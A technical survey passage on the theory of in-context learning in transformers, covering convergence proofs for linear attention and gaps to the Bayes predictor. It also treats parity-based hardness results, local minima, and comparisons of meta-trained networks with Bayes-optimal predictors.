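Proving convergence means showing where training takes the weights from their starting values, not just that weights for a predictor exist. For in-context learning, most convergence theorems concern linear regression with a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. In that setting, gradient descent provably finds the best weights for this layer, but they do not give the Bayes predictor.

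### One layer of linear attention

Each task is a weight vector w from a Gaussian prior with mean zero. The context holds N inputs xᵢ with their values yᵢ = w·xᵢ, in some papers with added noise, and the network must predict the value at a new input x. Without the softmax, and with the irrelevant weights left out, the layer's prediction is

v · (1/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · Ax),

where the matrix A and the number v are trainable. This is the prediction one gets by starting from a weight estimate of zero and taking one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the context, with the matrix vA as the step size. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, found in experiments that a trained layer of this kind predicts almost exactly as one gradient step does.

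The theorems usually replace ordinary training with gradient flow on the population loss. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights follow a differential equation. The population loss is the expected loss over the whole task prior, as if the training set were infinite. These idealisations remove finite-data error and the randomness of training batches.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow then reaches a global minimum. The idea of their proof fits into a problem with one dimension and one example, in which the weight, the input and the noise are all standard normal. The layer estimates w as vaxy, where a and v are now two numbers. Half its expected squared error is

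L = ½[4(va)² − 2va + 1],

because x²y² has mean 4 and wxy has mean 1. The loss depends only on the product va and is lowest at va = 1/4. As a function of a and v separately, however, it is not convex, and its gradient also vanishes at a = v = 0, where the loss is not minimal. Gradient flow follows

da/dt = v(1 − 4va) and dv/dt = a(1 − 4va).

Convergence depends on the starting point even in this tiny problem. If a and v both start at 0.1, they grow to 0.5 and their product reaches 1/4. If a starts at 0.1 and v starts at −0.1, both go to zero, and the layer ends up predicting 0 for every input.

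Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality to show that gradient flow does not stall before reaching the minimum. Under this inequality, the squared length of the gradient is at least μ times the excess loss (the loss above its minimum), for some μ > 0. Since gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). In the example, the squared length of the gradient is exactly 8(a² + v²) times the excess loss. This factor is 0.16 when a and v are both 0.1 and rises to 4 near the minimum, so the excess loss shrinks slowly at first when the initial weights are small.

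In d dimensions there are d² + 1 coupled differential equations. The proof shows that the other weights stay at zero if they start there, and that every global minimum of what remains satisfies vA = Γ⁻¹, with

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ / N) I.

Here Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, tr Λ is the sum of its diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix.

The theorem requires v to start at a positive value σ and A to start at σ times a positive semidefinite matrix of norm 1, which excludes the opposite signs that made the second run above fail. The scale must also satisfy σ²‖Γ‖√d < 2, so that the starting loss is below the loss at zero weights. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so the weights cannot fall back to zero. The theorem also assumes infinitely many tasks, contexts of one fixed length, noise-free values, and Gaussian inputs with the same covariance in every task. (Without noise,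 the 4 in the example becomes a 3.) Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave finite step sizes and other initialisations to future work.

### Where the minimum lies

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, had already located the same minimum by studying the loss landscape. They too assume Gaussian inputs, noise-free values and the population loss. They need no assumption about initialisation because they prove only where the minimum lies, not whether training reaches it.

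The results for deeper networks are weaker. For two layers, if the inputs have equal variance in every direction and the weight matrices are restricted to a sparse, symmetric form, the global minimum carries out two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For any number of layers, certain weights that carry out one gradient step per layer are proved to be critical points, where the gradient is zero or arbitrarily close to it, but these may be minima or saddles. In experiments, three-layer networks learned weights with the predicted structure and reached a loss close to zero, which suggests a global minimum but doesn't prove it.

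Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient flow on a looped linear transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly, converges to a solution that implements several steps of gradient descent. Reusing the same weights leaves far fewer to track during training than if each layer had its own.

### The best linear-attention predictor is not the Bayes predictor

In the one-example problem, if training succeeds completely, it ends at the estimate xy/4 of the weight w. The mean squared error of this estimate is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and the error in predicting wx at a new standard normal input is the same. No other setting of the layer's weights does better, so xy/4 is the best-in-class predictor.

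The Bayes estimate is the posterior mean, xy/(x² + 1). The posterior variance is 1/(x² + 1), which averages about 0.656 over standard normal inputs. The layer's mean squared error is 0.75, so its gap to Bayes is about 0.094. All of this gap is representation error, because training on the population loss eliminates finite-data error and gradient flow has reached the minimum.

Linear attention multiplies xy by a fixed number, while the Bayes predictor divides xy by a quantity that depends on x. If x and y are both 3, linear attention estimates the weight as 2.25 and the Bayes predictor as 0.9. If both are 0.5, the estimates are 0.0625 and 0.2. Linear attention therefore relies too much on examples with large inputs and too little on those with small ones.

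Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, give a formula for the best step size that makes the relation to the Bayes predictor explicit. Write g for the sum of the yᵢxᵢ and ŵ for the Bayes estimate. The best step is

η = E[ŵ·g] / E[‖g‖²],

the coefficient one would get by regressing the Bayes estimate on g. In the example this is again 1/4. Minimising the loss brings the layer as close to the Bayes predictor as one gradient step can come.

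More layers reduce the error in the example. Two gradient steps give an estimate of the form xy(c₁ − c₂x²), which begins to approximate the division by x² + 1. With step sizes of about 0.29 and 0.13 the error falls to 0.692, and a looped layer that takes two steps of size 0.2 reaches 0.696. No fixed number of steps can produce the Bayes estimate, because the steps give a polynomial in x and y, and 1/(x² + 1) is not a polynomial.

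### When longer contexts remove the difference

*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula for the best layer to noisy values. In the one-dimensional problem with N examples, the best layer's estimate is Σ xᵢyᵢ/(N + 3), and its error is 3/(N + 3).

| Examples in the context | Error of the best linear-attention layer | Error of the Bayes predictor | Difference |
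|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.656 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.429 | 0.269 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.108 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

The difference between the two errors grows up to four examples and then shrinks towards zero, but their ratio keeps rising towards 3. For large N, the layer's error is about 3/N and the Bayes predictor's is about 1/N. Of the layer's 3/N, 1/N comes from noise in the values and 2/N from chance variation in the sum of the xᵢ², which the Bayes predictor divides out.

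In d dimensions, with inputs and weights of variance 1 in every direction and noise variance σ², the ratio tends to (d + 1 + σ²)/σ². For 20 dimensions, it is 22 if the noise variance is 1, but only about 2 if the noise variance is 20. Accordingly, Wu and colleagues assume that the noise is at least comparable to the signal when they show that the pretrained layer performs within a constant factor of the Bayes predictor. They also state that the two estimators are different. The layer compares worst with the Bayes predictor when there is no noise, which is the setting of the first convergence theorem. In that setting, the Bayes predictor recovers w exactly from d independent examples, whereas the layer's error is still d(d + 1)/(N + d + 1).

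The contexts must also be long during training. If a layer trains on ten examples per task in the noisy one-dimensional problem and is then tested with unlimited examples, its estimate converges to 10/13 of the true weight and its error to 0.053, while the Bayes predictor's error goes to zero. The layer can also fall short of the Bayes predictor when test contexts are much shorter than training contexts. Wu and colleagues consider inputs whose variance in coordinate i falls off as 1/i². Their formulas imply that if test contexts are a sixteenth as long as training contexts, the layer's error is about four times the Bayes predictor's, up to constant factors.

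Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum when the input covariance varies from task to task, under a similar condition on initialisation. However, the layer's error does not vanish at any context length, because the layer applies one fixed matrix vA to all tasks, although the correct matrix differs between them. If the variance of each input coordinate follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the layer's average prediction tends to one third of the correct value as contexts grow, and its squared error remains a third of the error from always predicting zero. Least squares adjusts to each task's covariance and would make no error on these noise-free tasks.

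Linear attention alone also fails when the prior has a non-zero mean. If weights cluster around 3, a good predictor should start from 3 and use the context to adjust that estimate, but the layer's gradient step starts from 0. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove that adding a linear feed-forward layer lets the step start from the prior mean. In the one-example problem, the best estimator of this kind has an error of 0.75 whatever the mean is. They also prove that gradient flow finds the best starting point and step size when only these are trained, which is a simpler problem than training all of the block's weight matrices.

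Wu and colleagues drop the assumption of infinitely many tasks. They train by stochastic gradient descent, with one new task per step and a step size that decreases on a fixed schedule. In the worst case, the excess loss over the best layer is of order d²/T after T tasks, up to logarithmic factors, and it is smaller if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. They get this bound by training the product vA as a single matrix, which makes the loss convex and allows training to start from zero. They leave the original, non-convex parametrisation for future work.

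### Markov chains

For first-order Markov chains, the Bayes predictor counts which symbols have followed the current one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers on chains with two or three symbols and uniformly random transition probabilities. The networks first gave every symbol the same probability. They then predicted each symbol according to its frequency in the context, and the loss hardly changed for a long time. Finally, an induction head formed, and the loss dropped quickly to near the Bayes-optimal value. After A B A A B A B A, a network that relies on symbol frequencies gives B a probability of about 3/8, its share of the sequence, while the Bayes predictor gives it 4/6.

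Edelman and colleagues explain this order with a reduced model that has two sets of weights. A matrix W compares the current symbol with earlier ones, and a vector v determines how far back the model attends from each position. In the correct solution, W is the identity matrix, so that only equal symbols match, and v puts all its weight on one step back.

All weights start uniform. In the first gradient step on two-symbol chains, the diagonal entries of W grow about four times as much as the others, so symbol matching starts to form. But the gradient for v contains almost no information about the right distance and mostly favours looking at the current position. If W changes slowly, the model then has a nearly uniform W and a v that favours the current position, so it in effect forecasts from symbol frequencies. The entry of v for looking one step back becomes the largest only in the second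 step, when W already favours matches.

Two further experiments support this account. When Edelman and colleagues changed the prior so that symbol frequencies carried no information, the transformers learned much faster and skipped the long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The calculation also predicts that v will temporarily favour looking back three, five or any other odd number of steps, though only one step back is useful, and the trained transformers showed the same pattern.

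The convergence theorem is narrow. With suitable learning rates and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), two gradient steps take the reduced model to the correct solution, provided that the second step uses only chosen "hard" chains, which carry the most information about that solution. The loss is a margin loss, which penalises the model unless the correct symbol scores higher than the others by a set amount. The posterior predictive minimises log loss but not this margin loss. The solution outputs raw counts, which still need smoothing and rescaling to become the Bayes forecast. The theorem establishes that gradient descent can build an induction head, but the evidence that the full transformers came close to the Bayes-optimal log loss is experimental.

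Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, treat a more general source, in which each position in the sequence depends on a particular earlier position, its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in all sequences, but the transition probabilities change from one sequence to the next. They prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns the pattern of parents in its first attention layer. The gradient for a pair of positions reflects how much information the two symbols carry about each other. A symbol shares more information with its parent than with its parent's own ancestors, so the correct connection grows fastest. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous position, and the transformer learns an induction head.

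Their proof assumes the layers are trained one after the other, so it doesn't have to track two layers changing at once. Ordinary training updates both together, and Edelman and colleagues found that the interaction between the layers explains much of the delay.

### Learning from a teacher

Some recent proofs replace the prediction loss altogether and train the network to copy a known algorithm. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study classification, where the label yᵢ is the sign of θ·xᵢ for a hidden direction θ. They use softmax attention, which suits this problem. If the current estimate is u, one step of normalised gradient descent on the exponential loss is

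u ← u + η Σ sᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with sᵢ proportional to exp(−yᵢ u·xᵢ),

where the sᵢ sum to one. These are softmax weights, and they are largest for the examples that u currently fits worst.

Zhang and Cao train a single layer to reproduce one step of ordinary gradient descent, then apply the trained layer repeatedly. They prove that the training problem has a unique minimiser and that training converges to it at an exponential rate. The layer learns the normalised step, even though it is trained to reproduce unnormalised ones. Applying it repeatedly moves the estimate towards the maximum-margin direction, which puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the closest example.

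The maximum-margin classifier is good, but it is not the Bayes predictor. Suppose the prior on θ is uniform over directions in the plane, and the examples (3, 0) and (0, 1) both have label +1. Then θ is between 0 and 90 degrees, with every direction equally likely. The maximum-margin direction is at about 72 degrees, because the longer example can be closer in angle to the decision boundary and still have the same margin. For a new input at −30 degrees, the label is +1 whenever θ is below 60 degrees. The Bayes predictor therefore gives +1 a probability of 2/3, but the maximum-margin classifier outputs −1.

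In in-context reinforcement learning, a network improves a policy from a record of actions and rewards. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) train a linear-attention layer to copy the updates of SARSA, a standard algorithm for estimating the long-run value of actions. The optimal weights form a continuous family because one matrix can grow while another shrinks to compensate. Liang and Lai prove that gradient flow converges exponentially fast to a member of this family if it starts close enough to the family and certain blocks of weights start at zero. This local guarantee does not show that training from an ordinary random initialisation gets close enough for it to apply.

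In both papers, successful training makes the network copy its teacher. A network that perfectly copies a gradient step or a SARSA update therefore differs from the Bayes predictor as much as that algorithm does. A teacher that output exact posterior means would avoid this problem, but building one requires already being able to compute those means.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, study a different kind of teacher, a single fixed function such as a convolution layer with average pooling. The student is one softmax attention layer whose attention depends only on positions. They prove that after T steps of ordinary gradient descent on the population loss, the excess loss is proportional to 1/T, with matching upper and lower bounds. Because the teacher is the same for every input, the prior contains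 only one task, and the network has no task to infer from its context. The Bayes predictor is therefore the teacher itself.

The table sets out what each proof covers.

| Work and task | Architecture | Training procedure | What is proved | Is the limit the Bayes predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett: noise-free linear regression | One linear-attention layer | Gradient flow on the population loss, special initialisation | Convergence to a global minimum | No; the error difference vanishes as training and test contexts grow, if the input covariance is fixed |
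| Ahn and colleagues: noise-free linear regression | One or more linear-attention layers | None analysed | Global minimum for one layer and for a restricted two-layer form; critical points for more | No |
| Wu and colleagues: noisy linear regression | One gradient step with a trainable matrix | Stochastic gradient descent, one new task per step | Excess loss falls as the number of tasks grows | No; within a constant factor if noise is strong and context lengths match |
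| Zhang, Wu and Bartlett: regression with a non-zero prior mean | One gradient step with a trainable starting point | Gradient flow on the population loss | Convergence to the best such step | No; close to it under a similar noise condition |
| Edelman and colleagues: first-order Markov chains | Reduced two-layer attention model | Two gradient steps on a margin loss, the second on hard examples | The model counts what followed the current symbol | No; it outputs counts, not smoothed probabilities |
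| Nichani, Damian and Lee: sequences with a hidden causal graph | Simplified two-layer transformer | Gradient descent, one layer after the other | The first layer learns the graph | Only approximately, for long sequences |
| Zhang and Cao: linear classification | One softmax layer, applied repeatedly | Copying one step of gradient descent | Convergence to a unique minimiser | No; it tends to the maximum-margin direction |
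| Liang and Lai: reinforcement learning | One linear-attention layer | Copying a teacher's update by gradient flow | Convergence from starting points near the optimum | No; the limit is the teacher's update |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues: one fixed function | One softmax layer with position-only attention | Gradient descent on the population loss | Excess loss proportional to 1/T | Yes, but only because there is a single task |

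## Why there is no general guarantee that training succeeds

Each convergence theorem above covers one simplified architecture and one kind of task. Under a general guarantee, standard training would bring a network of modest size close to the Bayes predictor in feasible time, for every task prior whose Bayes predictor such a network can represent. Standard training means starting from random weights and running stochastic gradient descent, or a variant such as Adam, on batches of sequences. Feasible means that the numbers of weights, sequences and steps grow at most polynomially with problem size.

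A single family of tasks would refute a general guarantee if its Bayes predictor were simple and training still failed. Finding the weights with the lowest loss on an arbitrary training set is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also solve thousands of problems that have no known polynomial-time method. This result does not refute the guarantee, because sequences from a prior with a simple Bayes predictor are not an arbitrary training set.

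### A parity that never changes

Suppose every sequence contains two random strings of d bits, each followed by a label. In half of the sequences, the label is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones at certain hidden positions and 0 otherwise. In the other half, the labels are reversed. The set S of hidden positions is the same in every sequence, so the prior contains only two tasks. (In the earlier parity example, each task had its own hidden set, and the Bayes predictor was too costly to compute.)

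The Bayes predictor gives each value of the first label a probability of 1/2. It then compares the first label with the first string to determine whether the labels are reversed, and predicts the second label with certainty. This second prediction is the parity of the first label and the bits at the hidden positions in both strings. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows that a network with one hidden layer about one and a half times as wide as its input can represent any parity. For d = 30, the two strings and the first label make 61 input bits, so about 92 hidden units are enough.

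Finding S also takes little data. Each sequence gives one linear equation about S modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination usually finds S from a few more than d sequences. A network that has learned nothing about S has a loss of 1 bit on the second label, while the Bayes predictor has zero loss.

Gradient descent has trouble because the gradient hardly depends on S. Code the labels as +1 and −1. Write h for the correct second label as a function of the input, p for the network's output, and g for the vector of derivatives of p with respect to the weights. Under squared loss, the gradient of the expected loss is

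E[(p − h)g] = E[pg] − E[hg].

The first term is the same for every S. The second consists of the correlations (expected products) between h and each derivative gⱼ.

There are 2^d possible sets, and any two of them give functions h that agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. No single function can correlate strongly with many such functions. By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all 2^d of them add up to at most E[gⱼ²]. For example, the function of two bits that is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise has a correlation of 1/4 or −1/4 with each of the four parities of two bits. The squares add up to 1/4, which is also the function's mean square. Dividing by the number of sets and adding up over all weights gives

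average over S of ‖E[hg]‖² ≤ G²/2^d, where G² = E‖g‖².

The left-hand side is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient across the possible sets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for losses that are functions of the product ph with a slope of at most 1. Log loss is one of these, up to the choice of unit, if p is the log-odds.

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on S typically has length at most G/32,768. Averaging over a batch of m sequences leaves noise of roughly G/√m, so the batch would need about a billion sequences to reduce the noise to the size of this signal. For d = 100, the signal is below 10⁻¹⁵ G, far smaller than the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for any architecture at any fixed setting of the weights, so extra layers help only if they make G exponentially large.

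Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on a single parity over a randomly chosen hidden subset of d input bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at about d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing in reasonable time. The researchers attribute this to the loss surface being almost the same for every hidden subset, rather than to local minima or saddle points.

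Computer scientists had already reached a similar conclusion for statistical-query algorithms, which receive approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. These algorithms, which include gradient descent with slightly inexact gradients, cannot learn parities efficiently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar bound by Shamir for continuous inputs, which applies to periodic functions of v·x, where v is a hidden direction and x has a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the variance argument to functions that are only almost pairwise independent.

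### Networks built to imitate other learners

A tiny variance at each fixed point is strong evidence of failure but does not prove it. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent fails on parities of n bits when it uses the gradient of the expected loss plus a little random noise. For large n, no network of polynomial size, whatever its initial weights, exceeds an accuracy of 1/2 by more than 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. The result holds for noise variance as small as 2^(−n/10), provided that the learning rate and the range of the gradients do not exceed 2^(n/10). Gaussian elimination would still learn the parity if the labels had noise this small.

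Their more general bound shows what matters besides the number of functions. After training on batches of m examples, the accuracy is at most

1/2 + (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and J is the total length of the gradient steps that the network would take on random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the family. For parities of k out of 100 positions, C is about 1/161,700 if k is 3 and about 1/(1.7 × 10¹³) if k is 10. Abbe and Sandon conclude that full-gradient descent can learn parities of k positions in polynomial time only if k stays bounded as n grows.

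With m = 1 the bound is no longer useful, and they prove that training can succeed. If any polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of functions from samples, then some polynomial-size network, trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time, learns it almost as accurately. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), an earlier paper by Abbe and Sandon, explains why this is possible. Gradients on individual random inputs can reveal the parity even though averaging them hides it.

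The network in this theorem works like a computer. Its initial weights encode a program, and each gradient step writes information about the latest example into weights that serve as memory. For the fixed parity, the program could be Gaussian elimination. The initial weights do not depend on S, so the designer has not built the answer into them.

However, the designer has built the learning algorithm into the network. Standard training starts from random weights, which contain no such program, and averages gradients over batches. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with a network that imitates it. They also note that random initial weights treat all input positions alike, so if training fails on a randomly chosen S from every starting point, it must also fail on a typical particular S from a random starting point.

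The proof still has a gap, because the negative theorems require added noise and batches that are large compared with the other quantities in the bound. For noiseless training with small batches, starting from random weights, Abbe and Sandon only conjecture that training fails whenever the target's correlation with a random network is small enough. The evidence for this conjecture comes from experiments like the one above.

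A cryptographic argument avoids the gap. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips. If such a function replaces the parity in the example, with the same key in all sequences, a polynomial-size network with the key in its weights predicts the second label perfectly. No polynomial-time training procedure can get the loss noticeably below 1 bit, because doing so would distinguish the function from random labels. If pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, the general guarantee is false for every optimiser and every feasible way of choosing the initial weights. Abbe and Sandon's theorem doesn't conflict with this, since it covers only families that some efficient algorithm can learn.

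### An optimum that the layer may not reach

Hidden keys and parities are artificial, but difficulties also arise with Markov chains. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, study prompts that each contain n short binary chains. All chains in a prompt have the same transition probabilities, which change from prompt to prompt. The network sees the first d states of a further chain and must predict the next one. One layer of linear attention outputs

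Σ (b · GAⱼ) xⱼ, summed over the d known states xⱼ of that chain.

The matrix G contains averages of products of states over the example chains, and the vectors b and Aⱼ are trainable. Because b multiplies every Aⱼ, the loss is not convex in the weights. Ding and colleagues replace the coefficient of each distinct entry of G with a free parameter. In this larger space the expected squared loss is strictly convex, and they give a formula for its only minimum.

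The enlarged space has d(d + 1)(d + 2)/2 dimensions, while the layer has (d + 1)² relevant weights. For d = 5 that is 105 dimensions and 36 weights, so most points in the enlarged space correspond to no weights. Ding and colleagues find weights that realise the optimum for chains of two states, but give an example with three states where none exist. One can check this from their numbers. The coefficients of x₁ would have to come from multiplying out (b·s)(A₁·s), where s is a vector of variables. The symmetric matrix of such a product has determinant zero, but the matrix for the optimum has determinant about 0.26. The resulting difference in loss is representation error, so no optimiser can remove it.

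Ding and colleagues also state that recovering the layer's weights from the optimum in the enlarged space is NP-hard in general. This would be a difficulty for optimisation, since a training method that always found such weights would solve an NP-hard problem. The problem also includes deciding whether the weights exist, so the result would apply equally to realisability.

The paper establishes the realisability gap, but its hardness proof does not cover the layer itself. The proof applies to a wider class of equations, b·DᵣAⱼ = Xᵣ, in which one may choose the matrices Dᵣ freely and fix some of the unknowns in advance, whereas in the layer the matrices are fixed and all the weights are free. The layer's equations involve products of two linear expressions, all sharing the factor b. Factoring one non-zero quadratic expression leaves at most two candidates for b, up to scale, and each Aⱼ then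 follows from linear equations. Recovering exact weights, where they exist, is therefore a matter of linear algebra. Finding the best weights when no exact ones exist may still be hard, but the proof does not address this.

Even the optimum in the enlarged space is not the Bayes predictor. If all the known states of the last chain are 0, it outputs 0 whatever the examples contain. Suppose the chains have two states, and the next state is 1 in 8 of the 10 examples that start with 0. If the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly, the Bayes predictor gives 1 a probability of 9/12 after a 0.

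In *In-context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a related limit for continuous states. They prove that the error of a single linear layer has a lower bound that does not shrink to zero, whereas transformers of logarithmic depth can match the error bounds of least squares. They attribute the difference to the dependence between successive observations.

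### Local minima and saddle points

Training may not find the Bayes predictor even when the network can represent it. Makkuva and colleagues (*Attention with Markov*, 2024) studied one-layer transformers trained on a single binary Markov chain. Because the prior contains one task, the Bayes predictor needs only the current symbol to output the transition probabilities. They proved that the loss can have a bad local minimum where the network ignores the current symbol and outputs the overall frequency of each symbol. This occurs if the two probabilities of switching symbols sum to more than 1 and the network uses weight tying, a common design in which the same weights embed the input symbols and score the output symbols. Without weight tying, the same point is a saddle.

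A much smaller model shows how tying can have this effect. Let the log-odds of a 1 be c + uex, where x is the current symbol, e is the input weight and u is the output weight. Suppose the chain switches symbols with probability 0.8. At e = u = c = 0, the model always outputs 1/2 and its loss is 1 bit per symbol, compared with 0.722 for the Bayes predictor. A 1 should lower the odds of another 1, so the loss falls if e and u move away from zero with opposite signs and rises if their signs agree, which makes the point a saddle. With tied weights, u equals e and the log-odds are c + e²x. Any change in e then makes a second 1 more likely, which raises the loss, so the point is a minimum. In a full transformer, the feed-forward layer can make a 1 lower the odds of another 1, but small changes to the weights are not enough to produce this effect.

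Gradient descent usually leaves a saddle eventually, but it can stay at a local minimum indefinitely. In a follow-up, *Local to Global* (2024), Makkuva and colleagues showed that the initial weights and the switching probabilities determine whether training reaches a global or a local minimum. Ding and colleagues note in their summary of this work that deeper transformers do learn the transitions. These obstacles are much easier to remove than the parity problem, because one can untie the weights, add a layer or change the initialisation. However, they rule out a guarantee that holds regardless of these choices.

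### Theorems about minimisers and very wide networks

Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the gap between a transformer and the Bayes-optimal predictor holds for the exact minimiser of the training loss, which gradient descent may not find. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that training succeeds, although they describe it as implying that transformers select a Bayes-optimal procedure during pretraining.

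In the fixed-parity example, there is only one task if the labels are never reversed. If the parity is also extended smoothly from bits to real inputs, the Bayes predictor satisfies the theorem's smoothness condition. The theorem then bounds the gap of the exact minimiser, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds the parity. Nor is the bound useful for a network of modest size. For d = 30, the representation term is m^(−2/31), where m is the number of features. Ignoring constants, reducing this term to 0.01 takes 10³¹ features, though a network with about 45 hidden units can represent the parity.

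In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) extends the result to log loss and uses it to relate in-context learning to fine-tuning. Fan assumes a class of models rich enough to approximate the Bayes predictor and then considers a global minimiser of the expected loss, so the optimisation error is zero by assumption.

Some theorems on very wide networks analyse training. The mean-field approach lets the number of neurons go to infinity and tracks the distribution of their weights instead of each weight. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved that for networks with one hidden layer and sufficiently spread-out initial weights, if gradient flow on this distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, applied the approach to a feed-forward layer followed by linear attention. They found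 that if the attention weights adapt much faster than the rest, the loss landscape becomes benign and gradient flow almost always avoids saddles. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers*, let both width and depth go to infinity and proved that gradient flow with weak weight decay reaches a global minimum.

These results are compatible with the failure on parities because they don't guarantee polynomial width and time for every task family. Gradient flow uses exact gradients, so a signal of relative size 2^(−d/2) can still move the weights to the right values if training continues long enough. In a real run, rounding errors and noise from sampled batches drown out that signal.

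*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that, under a different scaling, wide networks barely move from their initial weights and behave like kernel regression. Such networks can provably fit their training sets, but this does not ensure good predictions on new sequences. After training on N examples, a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of N functions that do not depend on the labels. By the same reasoning as in Bessel's inequality, such sums can account for at most a fraction N/2^d of the variance of a parity, averaged over S. With d = 30 and a million examples, that is less than 0.1 per cent.

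### Worst cases and ordinary task families

One can reasonably object that nobody trains networks on secret keys, and that failures on such tasks are weak evidence about coins or regression. In ordinary families, simple statistics such as counts and sums already correlate with the right answer, so the gradient provides a useful signal from the start of training. The variance bound is also weak when there are few candidate functions, and it does not apply in this form when those functions correlate with each other.

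Wakayama and Suzuki provide some evidence from a GPT-2-type transformer they trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks for which the Bayes predictor has an exact formula. The gap to Bayes generally shrank as they increased the number N of training sequences or their length p. A formula based on pN and N explained 91 per cent of the variation in the gap, compared with 3 per cent for N alone and 2 per cent for p alone. With enough training, the network's error closely followed that of the Bayes predictor. The network used softmax attention, which their theorem does not cover.

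The form of the data can also make a hard family easy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks k images of sloping lines, with a label that depended on whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Networks trained on this label alone made no progress once k was large enough. When the training loss also rewarded the correct slope for each image, they learned the task in at most an eighth as many steps. Sequences in the fixed-parity family could similarly include the running parity after each bit. Each running parity would then depend only on the previous one, the current bit and whether that bit's position belongs to S, which leaves two candidate functions per step instead of 2^d in all.

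But hard components can occur in useful data too. Abbe and Sandon discuss arithmetic, graph connectivity and detecting communities in networks as other challenging cases. Failure on a small share of such sequences would be easy to overlook. If one sequence in a hundred came from the fixed-parity family and the trained network matched the Bayes predictor on all the others, complete failure on that family would raise the average loss on the second label by only 0.01 bits.

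## Trained networks compared with exact solutions: coins, bandits, switching sources and hidden Markov models

When a task has an exact solution, researchers can compare a trained network with the Bayes predictor, forecast by forecast, on the same sequences. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this for fourteen simple tasks. They also asked whether the networks' internal states change in the same way as the states of a Bayesian calculation.

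### Coins and bandits

Ten of the tasks are pure prediction. Three use coins, each with a different prior over the bias, and three use a three-sided die. The other four use continuous observations from an exponential or normal distribution with one unknown parameter. Each episode is a sequence of 20 steps. The Bayes predictor for any of these tasks needs only a few running totals. For a coin with a uniform prior, these are the number of heads plus one and the number of tails plus one.

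The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks in which trained gates control what the state keeps from one step to the next. For the prediction tasks, the state was 64 numbers. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task, starting from different random weights, for 10 million steps with log loss.

Mikulik and colleagues measured each network's distance from the Bayes predictor by summing the KL divergence between the two forecasts over the 20 steps of an episode, then averaging over 500 episodes. Because the episodes come from the task prior, this average is the gap to Bayes for a whole episode. Under the uniform prior, a network that always gave heads a probability of 1/2 would score 3.92 bits. A network that made the small error from the earlier example at every step, forecasting 0.70 instead of 0.667, would score about 0.07 bits. The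 trained networks scored so close to zero that Mikulik and colleagues call their behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimum.

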